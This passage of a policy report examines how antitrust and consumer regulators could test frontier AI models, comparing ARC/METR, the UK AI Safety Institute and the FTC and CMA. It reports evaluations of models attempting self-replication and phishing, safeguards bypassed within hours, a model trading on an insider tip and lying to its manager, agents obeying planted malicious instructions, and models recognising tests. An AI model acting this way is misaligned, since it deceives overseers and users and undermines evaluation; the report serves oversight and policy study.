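Competition law could affect safety without any case about a model's behaviour, by changing how much a developer gains from releasing first. For example, suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend three more months on safety tests. They are competing for $12 billion in profit, which they split equally if they release at the same time. If one releases three months earlier, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $4 billion. Skipping the tests costs a developer an average of $1 billion in accidents and lawsuits. The table shows one developer's profit in billions of dollars.

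| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer tests** | 6 | 4 |
| **First developer skips the tests** | 7 | 5 |

Each developer earns $1 billion more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and earn $5 billion each, although each would have earned $6 billion if both had tested. On this view, regulators who push for more competitors and narrower leads may be making AI more dangerous.

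The two developers could solve the problem by agreeing to test, but antitrust law exists to stop agreements such as one between competitors to delay their products. LawAI reported in 2024 that fear of antitrust enforcement had kept developers from cooperating on safety. It noted that, under the Defense Production Act as it then stood, the president could approve voluntary agreements and give the companies a defence against antitrust suits. Ferguson is suspicious of such exemptions and has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree limits on development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A joint delay would benefit the current leaders if it also applied to companies trying to catch up.

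The usual reply, that weak competition makes products worse, is persuasive for harms that customers notice. Hayter told the Lords that consumers could suffer from more false information and AI-enabled fraud if a few firms dominated, since customers without alternatives can't punish a careless supplier. A school can drop a chatbot that gives pupils bad advice, but it has much less reason to drop one because the developer's unreleased models attacked somebody else's website, and it may never find out about the attack.

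Consumer law changes the numbers in the table, so regulators don't have to choose between the two views. If the FTC could raise the expected cost of skipping the tests from $1 billion to $3 billion, the bottom row would fall to 5 and 3. Each developer would then do better by testing, regardless of what its rival did, and the developers would need no agreement or antitrust exemption. But this would deter only harms that the FTC can prove and punish, and its fines and settlements with technology companies have rarely come near $2 billion.

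## Comparison with the teams that tested frontier models in 2023

A regulator has to find out how a model behaves before it can bring a case about that behaviour. In 2023 a few teams outside the FTC and the CMA were already testing the behaviour of the most capable models. These teams had no legal powers. One of the best known was a small group at a nonprofit. The five requirements for auditing a model (skilled people, access, legal power, computing capacity and a mandate) help to explain why these teams, rather than the two regulators, ran the tests.

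### The outside testers of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outsiders to test it the same month. It engaged more than 50 experts before the release in March 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Their fields included biological and nuclear risks, chemistry, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. Neither the OT nor the DaTA unit seems to have recruited biologists or chemists, whose expertise would have been of little use in most of their cases.

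Some of the experts asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions about weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. But its longer answers were more likely to contain errors, and the testers couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI did not report how many people took part or how much their times varied, so the result is only a rough sign of how much the model would help someone.

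Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found alternative chemicals that were on sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at the tester's home even though the supplier had insisted on a university or laboratory address.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which ran the TaskRabbit exercise that the CMA later described, tested whether GPT-4 could make money, rent servers and set up copies of itself without human help. ARC placed the model in a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing a language model on a new server.

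*Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with Barnes, describes how her team at ARC tested the model. The testers gave it a task, watched where it failed, improved its instructions or tools, and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to use the internet, so a person browsed for it and followed its commands. Sometimes the testers picked the best of several outputs or corrected the model's false statements by hand.

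The testers deliberately corrected the model's mistakes, because a model that fails even with this help will probably fail without it. GPT-4 failed even with the help. In one phishing plan, for example, the email went out before anyone had built the fake website it linked to.

A consumer regulator would usually need a different test, because a deception case depends on how the product behaves for ordinary customers. An answer that a tester has selected or edited is poor evidence of that.

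ARC's access also limited its conclusions. It had several early versions of GPT-4 but not the released one, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. It also couldn't fine-tune the model, though fine-tuning might have removed some of the weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the released version and do fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge that version. The team, which called itself ARC Evals, wrote on its old website that it had not yet completed what it considered an authoritative evaluation of any model.

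The team does not seem to have published its budget. It needed little computing power of its own because GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's servers. By March 2024 it had become a separate nonprofit, METR, with 20 employees, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. The FTC, with a budget of about $430 million, could probably have paid for a team of that size. It would have had more trouble finding the people, and OpenAI would have had less reason to let an enforcement agency test an unreleased model.

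### The Foundation Model Taskforce

The British government gave its Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce, much more money. The £100 million it announced in 2023 was worth about $125 million, more than a quarter of the FTC's budget for the year. But this was start-up funding rather than an annual budget, and not all of it was for testing. The government told Parliament that the purpose was to help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI.

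Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience with frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June to 150 by the end of October (Hogarth, 2023). In February 2024 the team had 23 technical researchers with 168 years of experience between them, or about seven each (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*).

The Frontier AI Taskforce admitted that it couldn't compete with AI companies on pay, so it appealed to researchers' sense of mission. It also let its research director keep his post at Oxford and took on two founders of a partner organisation on secondment. The CMA and the FTC could offer public service too, but most of their cases were about things like advertising and online shopping, so a researcher worried about AI catastrophes would probably have preferred the taskforce.

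The taskforce worked with the data science team at 10 Downing Street to get computing capacity for fine-tuning models and studying their internals. It is unclear how much it got. The government was still planning the much larger Isambard-AI. STFC's *Design Specifications for AI Research Resource (RR)* lists more than 5,000 Nvidia processors for it, enough to run hundreds of copies of a model with 500 billion weights.

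Access to unreleased models took longer to arrange than hiring. Several companies had promised early and deeper access in June 2023, but at the end of October the taskforce was still working with them to secure it. On 2 November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and promised it priority use of Isambard-AI and other new machines, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. At the AI summit that week, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. Such tests had begun by February 2024, according to Hogarth.

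The taskforce's results from 2023 therefore seem to come mostly from models already on the market. Its researchers scored a set of language models on 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5 percent in 2021 to 60 percent in 2023 (AI Safety Institute, 2024). They also worked with the company Faculty AI to get round models' safeguards. Basic prompts succeeded immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

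The safeguards test would be strong evidence against a developer that advertised its model as secure, but AISI's summary does not name the models tested.

AISI also tested whether a model gave teenagers different career advice depending on their parents' wealth. It told the model about a teenager who liked French and history. When the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time. When they were less affluent, it did so 13 percent of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. CMA staff could have run this experiment on a public chatbot, and a company that advertised impartial career advice would have had to explain the result.

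Partner organisations did some of AISI's work on AI agents. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, had a language model trade shares for an imaginary company and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model bought the shares 70 percent of the time and often lied when its manager asked about the tip. This was one invented scenario, and AISI did not present it as a measure of how often deployed systems would do the same. AISI intended its summit demonstrations to show policymakers the state of the field rather than to serve as robust evaluations.

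### Consent and compulsion

The table's figures for the taskforce come from its own reports, and those for the DaTA unit come from Hayter's October 2023 letter.

| | ARC's evaluation team | Taskforce | FTC's OT | CMA's DaTA unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | A small team; number in early 2023 unknown | One frontier AI researcher in June 2023; 23 technical researchers by February 2024 | About 22 technologists planned across the FTC; number in the OT unknown | 32, including 12 data scientists and engineers |
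| Budget | Unknown | £100 million, not only for testing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Access to models | Early versions of GPT-4, without fine-tuning | Mostly public models; early access promised | Public products | Public products |
| Legal power | None | None | To demand documents, answers and testimony | To demand information in formal investigations |
| Computing | Little needed; amount unknown | Shared with 10 Downing Street; amount unknown | Unknown | Rented cloud; processing power unknown |
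| Mandate | Its own choice: mainly the risk of AI systems taking control | Misuse, harm to society and loss of control | Consumer protection and competition | Consumer protection and competition |
| Frontier models tested | GPT-4 and Claude | Several, mostly unnamed | None known | No audits of large language models |

The testers depended on the companies' consent. No law required developers to give METR access, and an evaluator that criticised a company risked losing access, as TIME reported. METR's policy director described its work with developers as closer to a research collaboration than to outside oversight. Barnes wanted the government to require companies to give organisations like hers access.

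AISI was in a similar position despite being part of the government. It called itself an independent evaluator and "not a regulator". It could give a developer feedback, but the developer remained responsible for deciding whether to release the model.

Unlike the teams that tested frontier models, the FTC and the CMA could compel a company to provide information, but they had not tested its models. If a developer refused to let an outside evaluator fine-tune a model, the evaluator could only accept the refusal or withdraw from the evaluation. The FTC could demand the emails about the refusal and learn whether the developer was protecting trade secrets, trying to meet a release date or worried about the results. But it couldn't learn from those emails what the fine-tuned model could do.

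Computing capacity was probably the least important of the five requirements in 2023. ARC did influential work with little computing power, and AISI's career test needed hardly any. Legal power was also unnecessary as long as companies cooperated. The regulators mainly lacked people who knew how to draw out a model's abilities, and a reason within their mandates to look for dangerous abilities.

### What outside reviewers said about regulators

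The British government's AI policy in 2023 relied on existing regulators, including the CMA. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, called for "an empowered and well-resourced regulatory ecosystem" in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). The institute objected that regulators would have to apply broad principles without new resources or enforcement powers, according to GRIP's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation*. In a briefing, it addressed its 18 recommendations to both the government and the taskforce.

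Its criticism was only partly true of the CMA, which had money for eight more data scientists and engineers and was due to gain a testing power over very large digital firms. The criticism was fair for ordinary consumer cases, where the CMA was not due to gain such a power.

Regulators could also share experts. *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether regulators saw a need to pool their knowledge and resources, and proposed a common hub. Sharing experts would suit model testing, since the CMA may need a specialist in language models for only a few weeks a year. But an investigation can last for years, and a shared expert may be busy elsewhere when the company hands over its data.

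Hayter wrote his letter for the inquiry that led to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), published on 2 February. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee argued that the government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted more attention to economic opportunities and to near-term risks to security and society. Antoniou's *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* (2024) lists regulatory oversight among the committee's priorities.

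The committee said that relying on existing regulators would work only if they had enough resources and powers. It recommended giving the main regulators standard powers to gather information about AI and to carry out governance, empirical and technical audits. The CMA could then have tested algorithms in all its work, which would have closed the gap Hayter had described.

Four days later, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation, the government announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills and tools, a tenth of what the taskforce had received. If a dozen regulators had shared the money equally, each would have had about £830,000. At £75,000 a person, including overheads, the CMA could have employed 11 more data scientists for one year. The government also promised to review gaps in regulators' powers but did not grant the standard audit powers.

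The House of Lords did not debate the committee's report until 21 November 2024, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). By then the committee's evidence about language models was about a year old. Lord Vallance, a science minister, replied for a new government.

### The testing institutes since 2023

The UK's AI Safety Institute continued to grow, and reported having more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That year it reported funding of £66 million a year.

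The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before and after release. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and has since taken a longer name. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its tests, agents built on one of these models were about 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The center needed consent to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, but not DeepSeek's, because anyone can download their weights.

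Even experienced testers now struggle to get enough time and access. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside teams have only days to examine a model before release. They often share one API connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so good behaviour during an evaluation is weaker evidence than it was in 2023. A regulator that hired a few specialists today would face the same difficulties, although the CMA could use its testing power to get more time with a model relevant to its digital markets work.

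The CMA and the FTC might get experts more quickly by borrowing them than by hiring them. It is unclear whether either institute has a working arrangement to lend them staff. The British institute has agreed to exchange staff with a foreign counterpart, so it has at least planned for secondments.

The institutes have two good reasons to be cautious. A developer that lets AISI test an unreleased model may become less cooperative if the same people later help to prosecute it. AISI also keeps its detailed methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, but a company in an enforcement case would be entitled to challenge the evidence and would want to see exactly how the testers had produced it. A regulator could reduce both problems by borrowing an institute's staff to design new tests, without using anything a company had shown the institute in confidence.

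Regulators can use some of the institutes' work without any arrangement with them. In June 2026 AISI publicly released more of its evaluation software. The same month it announced RealityTest, a benchmark that measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks, in text and speech across five languages. CMA or FTC staff would have a clear reason to run this kind of test, because a company whose shopping assistant claims to be human may be breaking consumer law in the UK or the US.
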